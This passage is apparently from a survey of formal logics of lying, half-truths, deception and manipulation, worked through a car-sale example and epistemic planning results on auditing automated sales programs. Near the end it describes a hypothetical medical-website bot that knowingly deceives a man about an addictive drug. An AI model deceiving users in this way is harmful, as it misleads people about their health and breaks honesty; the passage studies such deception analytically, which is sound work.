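The ranking supports the view that lying is a special wrong, against Saul, since it makes the method matter even when the outcome is the same. Preferring half-truths to withholding is harder to defend. Sakama and colleagues prove that anyone who tells a half-truth is also withholding the fact that the conclusion is false. The car seller hides the state of the engine, just as a silent seller would, and also says something to make the buyer think the engine is good. Under the maxims, he should prefer this to silence whenever both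 would sell the car. The maxims are meant to serve self-interest as well as morality, and Sakama and colleagues leave open when dishonesty is justified, but a sales program built on the maxims would try half-truths first.

### From dishonesty to deception

All these formulas describe the speaker. The buyer appears only in what the seller believes about her and wants her to believe. To define deception, which also requires an effect on her, Sakama and colleagues add an operator, ⇒, for "has as a consequence". If X ⇒ Y is true, then X and Y are both true, and Y is true in every world that the model selects as relevant to what happens when X is true. With it they define four kinds of deception:

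| Deception by | Formula |
|---|---|
| Lying | lie_ab(p) ⇒ B_b p |
| Bullshit | intentional bullshit_ab(p) ⇒ B_b p |
| Withholding | withholding_ab(p) ⇒ B_b ¬p |
| Half-truth | half-truth_ab(p, q) ⇒ B_b q |

The last formula is true in the car sale if the seller's half-truth led the buyer to believe that the car is sound. It also covers Chisholm and Feehan's case of sustaining a belief that the buyer already had.

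*Towards a Logical Analysis of Misleading and Trust Erosion* also concludes that a logic of misleading needs causality, along with belief, desire and intention. The paper distinguishes 81 variants of misleading along four dimensions.

Sakama and colleagues describe deception as causing a false belief, but none of their four formulas requires the belief to be false. Sartre's prisoner lied to his guards about where his comrade was hiding, and they believed him, so he satisfies the first formula even though what they believed was true. Adding ¬p to the formulas for lying and bullshit, p to the one for withholding, and ¬q to the one for half-truths would fix this. Another problem is that a speaker who withholds p intends only that the listener not believe p, but the formula for deception by withholding requires her to believe the opposite. A seller who wanted the buyer to remain ignorant would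 count as deceiving her if she drew the wrong conclusion.

### Two other definitions

Barry O'Neill, whose definition Sakama and colleagues discuss, had earlier written deception as:

I_a B_b p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ B_b p

A speaker deceives a listener, by O'Neill's definition, if the speaker intends the listener to believe p and believes that p is false, and the listener believes p. The definition does not require the speaker to do anything. Suppose the seller is at home asleep when the buyer's brother, who knows nothing about cars, tells her that the car is sound. The seller intends her to believe this and knows it is false, so he has deceived her by O'Neill's definition, a result that Sakama and colleagues call "rather odd".

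Firozabadi, Tan and Lee, in work on fraud that Sakama and colleagues also summarise, start from the act. They write E_a p for "a brings it about that p", and count an agent as deceptive in either of two cases:

¬B_a p ∧ E_a B_b p
B_a ¬p ∧ E_a B_b p

In the first, the agent makes someone believe p without believing it himself. In the second, he also believes that p is false. Fraud is violating an obligation and deceiving someone about having fulfilled it. Tan and Thoen, in *Modeling the Dynamics of Transferable Obligations in Business Procedures*, give the example of a bill of lading, a document that a shipping company issues when it receives a seller's goods. The buyer pays on seeing the bill, weeks before the goods arrive. A seller who sends a forged bill and ships nothing has broken his obligation while pretending to have met it.

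E is a success operator, meaning that whatever an agent brings about is true. The sleeping seller brought nothing about, so he is innocent. But the formulas don't specify how the agent brings something about. If Andrew operates on Ben's brain and so brings it about that Ben has a false belief, he deceives Ben by this definition, though not by Mahon's.

A rule's scope also depends on whether E includes acting through other people. Tan and Thoen exclude this by adopting the axiom that if a brings it about that c brings about p, then a has not brought about p himself. They add a second operator, G, for "ensures that", which covers both direct action and action through others. If the seller had an assistant mislead the buyer, he would violate a rule written with G but not one written with E.

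### A prohibition and some test cases

Using the half-truth formula, with the missing condition that the conclusion is false, a drafter could write:

¬((half-truth_sb(p, q) ⇒ B_b q) ∧ ¬q)

In words, the seller must not cause the buyer to have a false belief by telling her a half-truth. The logic cannot express "for every sentence", so the rule is a template with one formula for each choice of p and q. A system can break this rule, unlike the knowledge rule in the previous section.

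| Case | Does the seller break the rule? |
|---|---|
| He tells the buyer that the car passed, and she concludes that it is sound | Yes |
| He leaves the certificate on the dashboard for the same purpose, and it works | Yes, because communication need not use words |
| He tells a man he knows to be a mechanic | No, because he doesn't expect the mechanic to conclude that the car is sound |
| He takes the mechanic for a novice, and the mechanic isn't fooled | No, because no false belief results |
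| He thinks the engine is failing, but it is in fact good | No, because the buyer's belief is true |
| He tells everyone, knows that most will draw the wrong conclusion, and doesn't care | No, because he doesn't intend them to |
| The buyer remarks that the engine is obviously fine, and he says nothing | No, because he communicates nothing |

A drafter who wanted to forbid attempts could write ¬half-truth_sb(p, q). This would also cover the seller who tried to fool the mechanic and the seller who was wrong about the engine.

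Leaving out the indifferent seller is a bigger gap, since a business can mislead thousands of customers without wanting any of them to be misled. Firozabadi and colleagues' definition covers him, because the logic of E doesn't require intention. But it also covers Steffi, whose innocent remark about "Lewis and the Christians" made Paul expect a talk on C. S. Lewis. She believed that the talk was not on him, and she brought it about that Paul believed it was.

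The drafter could use the formula for withholding to cover the silent seller. But that would also forbid a householder from keeping quiet when a burglar asks where the valuables are, if the aim is to make the burglar look in the wrong room. Sakama and colleagues discuss a similar robbery, and treat withholding as immoral when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional duty to provide the information. They acknowledge that their logic cannot express any of these. Tan and Thoen's logic has an operator for what one agent owes another, which could express at least the duty.

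### Listeners who believe every consequence

An agent in this logic believes everything that follows from its beliefs, because of the first axiom of belief and a rule that every agent believes every logical truth. For example, someone who believes the axioms of arithmetic believes every theorem that follows from them. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. It affects most logics that represent belief with possible worlds, and Sakama and colleagues list it as an important limitation of their logic.

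In a rule about deception, this axiom gives the wrong answer for a seller who hides the truth in a document. Suppose he gives the buyer forty pages of accurate test results that imply the engine is failing, though only an expert would see it. Communication obeys the same axiom as belief, so he has communicated everything the results imply, including that the engine is failing, and the half-truth formula no longer applies. If he intends her to believe the results, he also intends her to believe that the engine is failing. He then cannot intend her to believe that it is sound, because intentions must be consistent. The logic therefore cannot describe a seller who gives the buyer an accurate document and counts on her not working out what it means.

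The logic also cannot represent mistakes in reasoning. A listener can start from a false belief, such as that every inspection covers the engine, but never draws an invalid inference. Sakama and colleagues mention a "lying machine" that Clark built in 2010, which reliably deceived ordinary people with arguments based on known illusions in human reasoning. Describing its victims in the logic would require replacing each fallacy with a false belief that makes the inference valid. A more direct solution is to model a listener who reasons only a limited number of steps.

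### Intention without a test

Whether the seller told a half-truth depends on whether he intended the buyer to believe q (I_s B_b q), and the logic treats intention as a primitive. A modeller draws arrows to the worlds that fit the seller's intentions, and the axioms require those intentions to be consistent and the seller to be aware of them. Nothing connects the arrows to what he does or would do in other circumstances. Two modellers could watch the same sale, draw different arrows, and reach opposite verdicts without either making a logical mistake.

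This is a bigger problem for someone who has to judge a real seller than for a philosopher, who can stipulate what the seller wants. A court infers intention from conduct, such as whether the seller changed the subject when the buyer asked about the engine. The logic can express what the court must find, but it doesn't provide a way to find it. Other work defines intention by an intervention, roughly by asking whether the seller would still have mentioned the inspection if doing so could not have affected the buyer's beliefs.

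### Beliefs that stand still

The logic also does not represent time. A formula is true or false at a world, and no operator describes how a statement changes the model. Sakama and colleagues say that a temporal or dynamic logic would better describe how a listener's beliefs change, but that they don't need one to define sincerity. The omission becomes a problem, however, when they define deception.

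The seller has deceived the buyer with a half-truth only if the half-truth formula and B_b q are both true at the same world. The half-truth formula includes ¬B_s B_b q, which means he does not believe that she thinks the car is sound. So if he sees from her face that the trick has worked, he no longer satisfies the definition. The obvious reading is that the formula describes his beliefs before he speaks and hers afterwards, but the logic cannot distinguish the two times.

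The logic also cannot show how further information might undo a half-truth. If the seller adds, "But it only covered the brakes," most buyers would stop inferring that the car is sound. Sakama and colleagues therefore say that a half-truth combined with another sincere statement need not be a half-truth. On their definitions it always is, provided the seller intends the buyer to believe the addition too. They write the buyer's inference as an ordinary "if p then q", and anyone who believes that also believes "if p and r then q", whatever r is. A buyer who takes a pass to mean a sound car therefore also takes a pass on the brakes alone to mean a sound car. The disclosure can help her only by making her give up the belief that a pass means a sound car. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) models such changes of belief by treating a lie as an action that transforms the listener's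 beliefs.

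## Lying as an operation on the listener's beliefs

Dynamic epistemic logic describes how beliefs change when people hear or see something. It treats a statement as an operation that turns one model of the listener's beliefs into another. The formula [p]q means "after the announcement of p, q is true". A logician tests it by carrying out the operation and checking whether q is true in the new model. This separates the listener's beliefs before a statement from those after it, which Sakama and colleagues' definitions did not do. Van Ditmarsch uses the logic to work out how a lie affects the beliefs of different listeners.

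### The same sentence, true and false

A simple model has two possible worlds, G, where the engine is good, and F, where it is failing. The buyer has no view about which world is actual, so her arrows lead from each world to both. Then someone tells her, "The engine is good."

The simplest operation deletes every world where the statement is false. This removes F, the world where the engine is failing, and in the remaining world the buyer believes that the engine is good. The operation works for true statements but not for lies. If the engine is failing, F is the actual world, so deleting it means we can no longer check what the buyer believes there.

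In 1997, Gerbrandy and Groeneveld proposed keeping both worlds and instead deleting the listener's arrows to any world where the statement is false.

| The buyer's arrows | Before | After "The engine is good" |
|---|---|---|
| From G | to G and F | to G |
| From F | to G and F | to G |

Whether the engine is good or failing, the same operation leaves the buyer with one arrow from the actual world, and it leads to G. Her new belief is true if the actual world is G and false if it is F.

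Van Ditmarsch writes [!p] for a truthful announcement of p and [¡p] for a lying one, and gives this axiom for a listener b:

[¡p]B_b q ↔ (¬p → B_b [!p]q)

If p is false, the buyer believes q after the lie if and only if she already believed that q would be true after a truthful announcement of p, because she cannot tell the lie from a truthful announcement.

With axioms like this one, a logician can rewrite any formula about announcements as a formula about present beliefs. If p and q are plain facts, announcing p makes the buyer believe q exactly when she already believes "if p then q". Sakama and colleagues' half-truth formula contains the same condition, since it requires the seller to believe that the buyer takes a pass to mean the car is sound. Their formula therefore predicts her reaction correctly if she deletes arrows in this way, but may not if she responds to statements differently.

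### Speakers inside and outside the model

So far the speaker has been an outside observer who is not part of the model. Van Ditmarsch compares this observer to a god or a devil, because it can see which world is actual. It is never unsure, its truthful statements are always true, and its lies are always false.

A seller can be unsure or wrong, so he needs his own arrows. Suppose he knows the state of the engine, so his arrows lead from G to G and from F to F. The engine is failing, and he says it is good. Treating this as an outside observer's lie that "the seller believes the engine is good" would delete everyone's arrows to F, including the seller's own, and leave him with no arrows from the actual world. Because his arrows would then reach no world where a statement could be false, he would believe everything, including his own lie.

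Van Ditmarsch therefore keeps all the speaker's arrows and removes only the listener's arrows to worlds where the speaker doesn't believe the statement. Afterwards the seller still believes that the engine is failing, while the buyer believes that it is good and that the seller thinks so too.

The operation on the listener's beliefs is the same whether the speaker is truthful, lying or bluffing. "Bluffing" is van Ditmarsch's word for what Sakama and colleagues call bullshit. A truthful speaker believes what he says, but it may still be false. Any speaker can tell his own lies from his mistakes, but a buyer who may herself be wrong about the engine generally cannot tell the seller's lies from his mistakes.

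### Credulous, sceptical and revising listeners

A buyer who already believes the opposite of what she hears could react in several ways. Van Ditmarsch models three kinds of listener:

- A credulous listener deletes arrows as described, even if she has none left afterwards.
- A sceptical listener does the same if she considers the statement possible, and otherwise ignores it.
- A revising listener ranks the worlds by plausibility. When she hears a statement, she moves the worlds where it is true above the rest and otherwise keeps her ranking.

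Suppose the engine is failing and the seller says it is good.

| Situation | Credulous buyer | Sceptical buyer | Revising buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She had no view | Believes it is good | Believes it is good | Believes it is good |
| She already believed it was failing | Believes everything, including contradictions | Still believes it is failing | Believes it is good |
| She had no view, heard the lie, and then hears the truth from a mechanic | Believes everything | Still believes it is good | Believes it is failing |

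If the buyer had no view about the engine, she believes the lie whether she is credulous, sceptical or revising. If she already believed, correctly, that the engine was failing, a revising buyer replaces that belief with the false one, a sceptical buyer keeps it, and a credulous buyer's beliefs become inconsistent. A prohibition on producing false beliefs therefore has no definite meaning until the drafter specifies how the listener updates her beliefs.

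None of the three is a good model of a customer. The sceptical buyer rejects lies that contradict what she believes, but once she has accepted a lie, she also rejects any truth that contradicts it. The revising buyer always believes the last thing she heard about the engine. Van Ditmarsch describes a film, *The Invention of Lying*, in which the hero announces a fact, then its negation, then the fact again, and his listeners believe him every time.

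A sceptic who rejects a lie may still form a false belief about the speaker. Van Ditmarsch mentions a charitable listener who concludes that the speaker is honestly mistaken. If the buyer reasons like that, she is right about the engine but wrongly thinks the seller was sincere.

Having several listeners complicates the analysis further, because one may find a statement believable when another doesn't. When an outside observer makes the statement, van Ditmarsch needs three cases for one sceptical listener and seven for two. A buyer who rejects an advertisement may also change her beliefs about other people, such as by suspecting that her neighbour has been fooled by it.

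Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, in *On the Logic of Lying*, also consider listeners who never believe anything. Their example is players of Liar's Dice, a game whose rules allow any claim, true or false. They quote Hannah Arendt's warning that constant lying in politics makes the public refuse to believe even the truth. Such listeners are a problem for a rule based on the listener's beliefs, because it would let a seller whom nobody believes lie as much as he likes.

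### When a disclosure helps

The update rule also determines whether a further statement can undo a half-truth. The car sale had four possible worlds. The inspection covered the whole car in worlds 1 and 2, and only the brakes in worlds 3 and 4. The engine is good in 1 and 3, and failing in 2 and 4. World 4 is the actual one. The buyer assumes that inspections cover the whole car, so her arrows lead only to 1 and 2. When the seller truthfully says "It passed", she loses the arrow to 2 and believes that the engine is good.

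Then he adds, "But it only covered the brakes." That is false in world 1, the only world she still considers possible. If she is credulous, she now believes everything, but if she is sceptical, she ignores the disclosure and still believes that the engine is good.

If she is a revising buyer, the disclosure moves worlds 3 and 4 to the top of her ranking. If she ranks those two equally, she no longer has a view about the engine, as in the earlier example of a plausibility order. A rule that lets a seller cure a half-truth by disclosing the missing fact works as its drafter would hope only if his customers revise their beliefs this way.

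### Statements that change their own truth

A statement about the listener's beliefs can become true or false because someone makes it. Suppose the seller truthfully tells the buyer, "The engine is failing and you don't believe it." Once she believes him about the engine, the second half becomes false. Logicians call his statement a Moore sentence, after the philosopher G. E. Moore.

*True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) shows that a lie can become true when the listener believes it, using statements of the form "p or you believe p". Suppose an engine is failing and a buyer has no view about it. An outside observer tells her, "The engine is good or you believe it is." Both halves are false. The buyer knows she doesn't believe the engine is good, so she concludes that it must be. She now believes it is good, which makes the statement true.

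| Type of statement | Before it is announced | Afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | true | true | The engine is good |
| Self-refuting | true | false | The engine is good and you don't believe it |
| True lie | false | true | The engine is good or you believe it is |
| Impossible lie | false | false | The engine is good |

A plain factual statement appears twice because announcing it doesn't change the engine or whether the statement is true.

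A seller can make a true statement that leaves the buyer with a false belief about an engine. An investigator who checked only whether the statement was true would clear the seller, so a rule against deception has to cover everything the listener comes to believe, including conclusions the speaker never stated.

A lie can also come true through a conversation. In a riddle that van Ditmarsch analyses, Anne and Bill each receive a natural number and know that the two numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne truthfully says she doesn't know Bill's number, which rules out her having 0. Bill lies and says he knows hers. If he had 1, he would know it by now, so Anne wrongly concludes that he has 1 and says she knows his number. If she had 4, she could not have believed him, so Bill can now work out that she has 2, which makes his lie true. Anne still believes that he has 1.

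Whether a speaker has deceived someone can also depend on when a rule tests the listener's beliefs. Ågotnes and colleagues describe Mei, who wants two shy friends, Yingtai and Shanbo, to come to a party. Each will come only if the other does, and neither plans to. Mei privately tells each that the other is coming, so both decide to come. If the rule tests their beliefs about who is coming as soon as Mei has spoken, she has deceived them. If it tests them at the party, those beliefs are true, though each friend still wrongly expects the other to be surprised.

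Repeating a statement can also change whether it is true. Ågotnes and colleagues conjectured which patterns of truth and falsehood a sentence can be guaranteed to follow when someone announces it repeatedly. *Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements* (Yamada, 2026) disproves the conjecture and gives a corrected classification, with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Successful statements stay true however often someone repeats them, but some true lies become false again, and some impossible lies become true at a later repetition. If an advertisement that runs every day makes claims about what people believe, testing it once may therefore not be enough.

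A rule also can't require that listeners end up believing every truth they hear. Nobody who has consistent beliefs and is right about what they believe can believe a Moore sentence about themselves, such as "it is raining and you don't believe it." For a single agent whose beliefs are all knowledge, *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026) links such unknowable sentences to those that become false after finitely many announcements.

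### Writing the prohibition

With these tools, a drafter can forbid an act by its result. Let α be any act available to the seller, and p any statement on a list that the drafter supplies:

[α]¬(B_b p ∧ ¬p ∧ B_s ¬p)

In words, no available act may lead to a model in which the buyer believes something false that the seller disbelieves. The list of statements can include ones about the seller's own mind, so the rule can cover a buyer who wrongly thinks the seller is sincere. The rule applies whether he speaks or leaves a certificate on the dashboard, as long as the model describes how each act affects her beliefs.

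Unlike Sakama and colleagues' formula, this rule covers the seller who tells everyone about the inspection and doesn't care what they conclude. It also covers Steffi's innocent remark about Lewis. It still permits bluffing, where the speaker has no belief either way, unless the drafter replaces B_s ¬p with ¬B_s p.

Suppose the buyer arrives believing that the engine is good, and the seller only says "Good morning." Afterwards she still believes something false that he disbelieves, so he has broken the rule. As written, the formula creates a duty to correct every false belief on the list. To forbid only new false beliefs, the drafter can add a condition:

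¬B_b p → [α]¬(B_b p ∧ ¬p ∧ B_s ¬p)

This version would excuse a seller who maintains a buyer's false belief. The drafter could cover that case by comparing the buyer's beliefs after the act with what she would have believed if the seller had done nothing, since both operations start from the same model.

A seller can break the rule by being honest if the buyer is credulous. Suppose she believes that the engine is good and he truthfully says it is failing. A credulous buyer accepts this without giving up her old belief. Since a contradiction implies everything, she ends up believing everything, including countless falsehoods that he disbelieves. A sceptical buyer rejects what he says because it contradicts her belief, so the truth has no effect on her. Only a buyer who replaces her old belief with the true one is better off for hearing it.

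A seller also needs to be able to tell whether he is complying, and he may be wrong about which customer is a novice. The drafter can make the rule depend on what he expects:

B_s [α]¬(B_b p ∧ ¬p)

Under this rule, the seller may do something only if he believes it won't leave the buyer with a false belief. He breaks the rule if he tries the inspection line on a mechanic he takes for a novice, even though the mechanic isn't fooled, but not if he tries it on a novice he sincerely takes for a mechanic.

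Similar concerns arise when AI systems change people's beliefs unintentionally. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, treat such changes as a safety problem. For example, a household robot that rearranges the kitchen cupboards may leave people not knowing where things are. Klassen et al. extend a reinforcement learning method for avoiding physical side effects so that it also prevents some epistemic ones, but only in certain cases.

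### Planning under the rule

To follow the rule, the seller has to predict how each available act would affect the buyer's beliefs. He also has to look ahead, because he could reach a point where every remaining act, including silence, would leave her with a false belief. Similarly, an auditor of an automated sales program wants to know whether any sequence of acts available to the program could deceive a buyer.

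Computer scientists call this the plan existence problem, the problem of deciding whether some sequence of available acts leads from a given starting model to one where a goal formula is true. The auditor makes the forbidden outcome the goal and, unlike a typical planner, hopes that no plan exists.

In epistemic planning, an act consists of one or more possible events. Each event has a precondition that determines the worlds where it can happen, and arrows between events represent each agent's uncertainty about which one is happening. The three events in van Ditmarsch's agent announcement are telling the truth, lying and bluffing. The speaker knows which one is happening, while a credulous listener always thinks it is the truthful one. The model after the act pairs each old world with every event that can happen there. If each act has two events that are possible in every world, ten acts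 turn one world into 1,024.

*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) reports that no algorithm can solve the plan existence problem in general, even with two agents and acts that change only beliefs. If acts change only beliefs and their preconditions mention only plain facts, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, the same class as checking an LTL formula. If acts are further restricted to certain types, such as public and private announcements, it becomes NP-complete, so a computer can quickly check a proposed plan but may need a long time to find one.

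Those easier cases don't cover a speaker who may lie, because the precondition for lying is itself a belief. Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, proves that the problem is undecidable with two or more agents when acts change only beliefs and preconditions may mention beliefs about facts but not beliefs about beliefs.

The proof uses a puzzle with tiles. Each tile has one string of 0s and 1s on top and another on the bottom. A solution is a row of tiles, with repeats allowed, that has the same string along the top as along the bottom. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists. Achilleos translates the puzzle into acts that first lengthen two chains of worlds, one for each string, and then remove matching symbols from their ends. A plan exists exactly if the puzzle has a solution, so no algorithm can decide in every case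 whether a plan exists.

The result rules out a general-purpose auditing program for all acts of this kind. It doesn't prove that an auditor's question about simple lies is undecidable, because these acts are more elaborate than "The engine is good". Achilleos also shows that the problem is decidable for a single agent that always knows what it does not know. An auditor could therefore model only the buyer and treat the seller as an outside observer talking to him, but she could not then represent the seller's mistakes or bluffs.

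*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) limits how many levels of belief about belief the planner considers, which makes the problem more manageable. This is practical for a seller trying to comply but riskier for an auditor, who could miss a trick like Pavel's truthful "Pinsk", which works only if Trofim has beliefs about Pavel's plans. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) uses neural networks to guide the search for a plan. This helps the auditor find a deceptive plan if one exists, but if the search runs out of time before finding one, the auditor still doesn't know whether the program is safe.

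### Degrees of belief, agency and intention

In van Ditmarsch's models, a listener believes a lie completely or not at all. If three people separately tell the buyer that the engine is good, she is no surer than if one of them had said it. The prohibition also doesn't cover a seller who makes her more confident of something false she already believed. Handling these cases requires a model that gives the listener probabilities, because plausibility rankings put worlds in order without measuring how much likelier one is than another.

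The logic also doesn't record who acted. Van Ditmarsch points out that it cannot distinguish an agent's truthful statement from an outside observer's announcement that the agent believes it. If the buyer's brother tells her that the seller thinks the engine is good, her beliefs can change just as they would if the seller had said so himself. The seller, who did nothing, escapes blame under the prohibition only because the drafter has listed which acts are his. Other logics, including Firozabadi and colleagues' logic of bringing things about, explicitly represent who acted.

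Van Ditmarsch leaves out intention so that he can study what a statement does once the listener has accepted it. In *On the Logic of Lying*, he and his colleagues suggest giving each agent a preference relation, separate from its arrows for belief, since people can believe things they wish were false. A model could then represent a seller who prefers the worlds where the buyer believes that the engine is good. But a seller with that preference might mention the inspection only because she asked whether there had been one. An investigator would need to know why he mentioned it to distinguish him from a seller who was trying to mislead her.

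## Manipulation as hidden influence on another's choices

The car seller kept a buyer talking until her last bus had gone, but he told her nothing false, and she had no false beliefs when she bought the car. A rule against producing false beliefs therefore doesn't cover him, although many people would say he manipulated her. Whether another rule about the listener's beliefs could cover him depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers have defined it in several incompatible ways.

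### Five accounts of manipulation

On one account, manipulation influences a person by bypassing her reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case if it worked as people imagine, because a message viewers didn't notice would change what they buy without giving them anything to think about. But people also accept most of what others tell them without deliberating. When a stranger tells the buyer that her bus leaves from across the road, she simply crosses, and the stranger hasn't manipulated her. A defender of the account could reply that she has good general reasons to trust strangers about bus stops, so she was implicitly using her reason. But she may have equally good reasons to trust sellers about inspections, and then the reply would imply that the half-truth wasn't manipulative either.

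"Bypass" is also hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people are well aware of guilt trips and nagging and can deliberate about them, so a strict reading doesn't count those as manipulation. If any non-rational influence counts, someone who dresses up for a job interview is a manipulator.

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals he himself thinks they should meet. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Noggle's account fits Iago, who gives Othello both false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. It also fits the seller who lets the buyer's son sit behind the wheel, if he thinks the boy's delight is a poor reason to buy a car. But Klenk's *Interpersonal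 Manipulation* describes a husband who cooks badly and tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats. If she rightly believes the threat, none of her beliefs or feelings need be faulty.

The husband's threat fits better with a third account, on which manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King gave an early example in 1986 of a patient who takes a drug because the doctor has made it clear that a refusal would be upsetting. But the half-truth about the inspection puts no pressure on anyone, so this account doesn't cover it. Joel Rudinow had already combined the two ideas in 1978, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers more cases, but it doesn't explain what a trick and a threat have in common.

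Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence decisions covertly by exploiting people's vulnerabilities. They call influence covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Both the half-truth and the missed bus fit this description. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, responds with counterexamples in which nothing is hidden. A father who wants his daughter to cancel a trip to New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she knows exactly what he is doing. An office worker openly tempts a rival, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that she will lose a promotion.

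Klenk himself thinks manipulators are careless about whether their method helps the other person see what reasons she has. A persuader meets two conditions: her method reveals reasons, and she would have chosen another if it had not. Anyone who fails either condition is manipulating. This covers the father, the husband and the seller, and also a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it and would have used any argument that won votes. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit, which involves carelessness about truth. In *Rethinking Manipulation* he replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested laziness and a manipulator can plan with great care.

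Read literally, the second condition implies that an honest mechanic manipulates a buyer if he tries to explain what is wrong with the engine but is so technical that she understands nothing. This is because his method reveals no reasons to her. Dropping the condition would avoid this odd result, and Klenk could then rely on the first condition alone to deal with the politician and the seller.

Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will fit every case. Cass Sunstein, who argues for a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. A drafter who follows him can target hidden influence without deciding whether an open guilt trip is also manipulation.

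### A logic of deliberate effects

Logicians have also formalised manipulation as hidden influence. *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* (Leturc and Bonnet, 2020) models manipulation as deliberately using another agent as an instrument while making sure that the victim doesn't find out. The logic must therefore distinguish what an agent does deliberately from the other consequences of its actions.

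Suppose a driver crashes his car on purpose to claim the insurance, and the crash kills someone. An earlier logic by Lorini and Sartor counts an effect as deliberate if the agent brought it about and it was not going to happen anyway. By that test, the driver deliberately killed the victim. Leturc and Bonnet disagree, so they use two operators. E_s p means s's actions lead to p, whether or not s had p in mind. D_s p means s deliberately brings p about. The driver's actions led to both the crash and the death, but only the crash was deliberate.

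E behaves like the operators for belief and knowledge, since an agent whose actions lead to p also brings about everything that p implies. D does not. The modeller lists, for each world, the sets of worlds that the agent deliberately aims at, and a larger set isn't deliberate just because it contains one on the list. Leturc and Bonnet add a few requirements:

- Whatever an agent brings about deliberately is an effect of its actions.
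- Nobody deliberately brings about a logical truth.
- Agents know what they are deliberately bringing about, and what they are not.
- An agent who deliberately brings about p and deliberately brings about q deliberately brings about both together.

The converse of the last requirement does not hold. In their example, someone who deliberately eats a hazelnut cake does not deliberately eat the dough and the hazelnuts as separate projects.

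With s for the seller and b for the buyer, the main definitions are as follows, leaving out an extra clause discussed below.

| Notion | Formula |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | D_s(E_b p ∧ ¬K_b D_s E_b p) |
| Coercion | D_s(D_b p ∧ K_b D_s D_b p) |
| Persuasion | D_s B_b p |
| Deception by hiding the source | D_s(B_b p ∧ ¬K_b D_s B_b p) |
| Deception by a credible lie | B_s ¬p ∧ D_s(B_b p ∧ ¬K_b B_s ¬p) |

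A seller manipulates a buyer into buying a car if he deliberately makes her act in a way that leads to the purchase and deliberately keeps her from knowing that he did so. This definition has eight variants, depending on whether the victim acts deliberately, whether the manipulator causes an action or prevents one, and whether the victim must not know about the influence or must not even believe in it. A buyer who rightly suspects the seller but isn't certain can still be a victim if the definition requires only that she not know about the influence, but not if it requires that she not believe in it.

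Leturc and Bonnet apply the definition to an online seller who tells a customer that she can trust him and is "free to check" the information herself. In one world he says this to build trust so that she will buy. In another she trusts him and buys, but he did not deliberately try to influence her. She can't tell these two worlds apart, so in the first she doesn't know that he is deliberately influencing her. He also intends her not to know, so he manipulates her. In a third world she buys without trusting him and knows that he meant to make her buy, which the logic classifies as coercion.

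That verdict is wrong, because nobody has threatened the customer in the third world. The formula for coercion doesn't mention threats or penalties, so an advertiser who labels an advertisement clearly, so that readers know its purpose, and gets them to buy would satisfy it as well as a robber with a gun. The formulas for deception are also broader than their names suggest. Someone who anonymously leaks a true report counts as deceiving its readers, because he hides the source. The car seller's half-truth counts as a credible lie, because the logic represents what he makes the buyer believe but has no operator for what he says.

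The extra clause causes a different problem by readmitting the side effects that D was designed to exclude. An agent can deliberately bring about several facts together without deliberately bringing about each one, so Leturc and Bonnet let each formula include one further fact that the agent brings about together with the rest. Suppose the seller deliberately parks the car by the road, with no thought of this buyer, and she buys it in every world of the model where he parks it there. She doesn't know that he deliberately made her buy it, because he didn't. "He parks it by the road" is then true in exactly the same worlds as "he parks it by the road, she buys it, and she doesn't know that he deliberately made her". Since D applies to sets of worlds, the second is deliberate if the first is, and the definition counts the seller as a manipulator.

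One theorem in Leturc and Bonnet's logic is useful for assigning blame. If an agent deliberately gets another to bring something about, the first agent's own actions have led to it. A seller therefore can't escape blame by sending an assistant, as he could under Tan and Thoen's axiom for "brings it about", which ruled this out. An auditor has to be careful with a negative result, because the definition covers only a finite list of facts that the agents can reason about. She can clear the seller only of schemes that appear on that list.

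### Influence through a change of belief

Leturc and Bonnet's formulas don't explain why the buyer does what the seller wants. *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) adds a model of how she chooses. Each possible future is good, neutral or bad for her. If she is an optimist, she picks an action whose best plausible outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative, while a pessimist compares the worst plausible outcomes.

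They then define three kinds of act:

- The seller influences the buyer to do something if he knowingly and avoidably sees to it that, if she is rational in one of these two ways, she will do it.
- He persuades her of p if he knowingly and avoidably sees to it that she will believe p.
- He deceives her about p if he persuades her of p while believing that p will be false.

According to a theorem, the seller influences the buyer to buy if he persuades her that buying might turn out well and that leaving will not, and he knows that she is an optimist and will be able to buy. She only has to regard a good outcome as plausible, so he can influence an optimist to buy a failing car without giving her any false belief about it. To influence a pessimist in the same way, he would have to persuade her that buying has no bad outcome, which is false if the engine is failing. A rule against false beliefs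 therefore protects pessimists better than optimists.

Bonnet and colleagues illustrate the definitions with John, who has back pain. A bot on a medical website tells him that a drug will end the pain without causing dependency, although it knows that the drug is addictive. John buys and takes the drug. His wife Ann learns of the danger and hides the pills, so he stops. The bot influenced John by deceiving him, while Ann did so by removing an option, which Bonnet and colleagues call regimentation. The seller also removed an option when he kept the buyer talking until she could no longer take the bus home.

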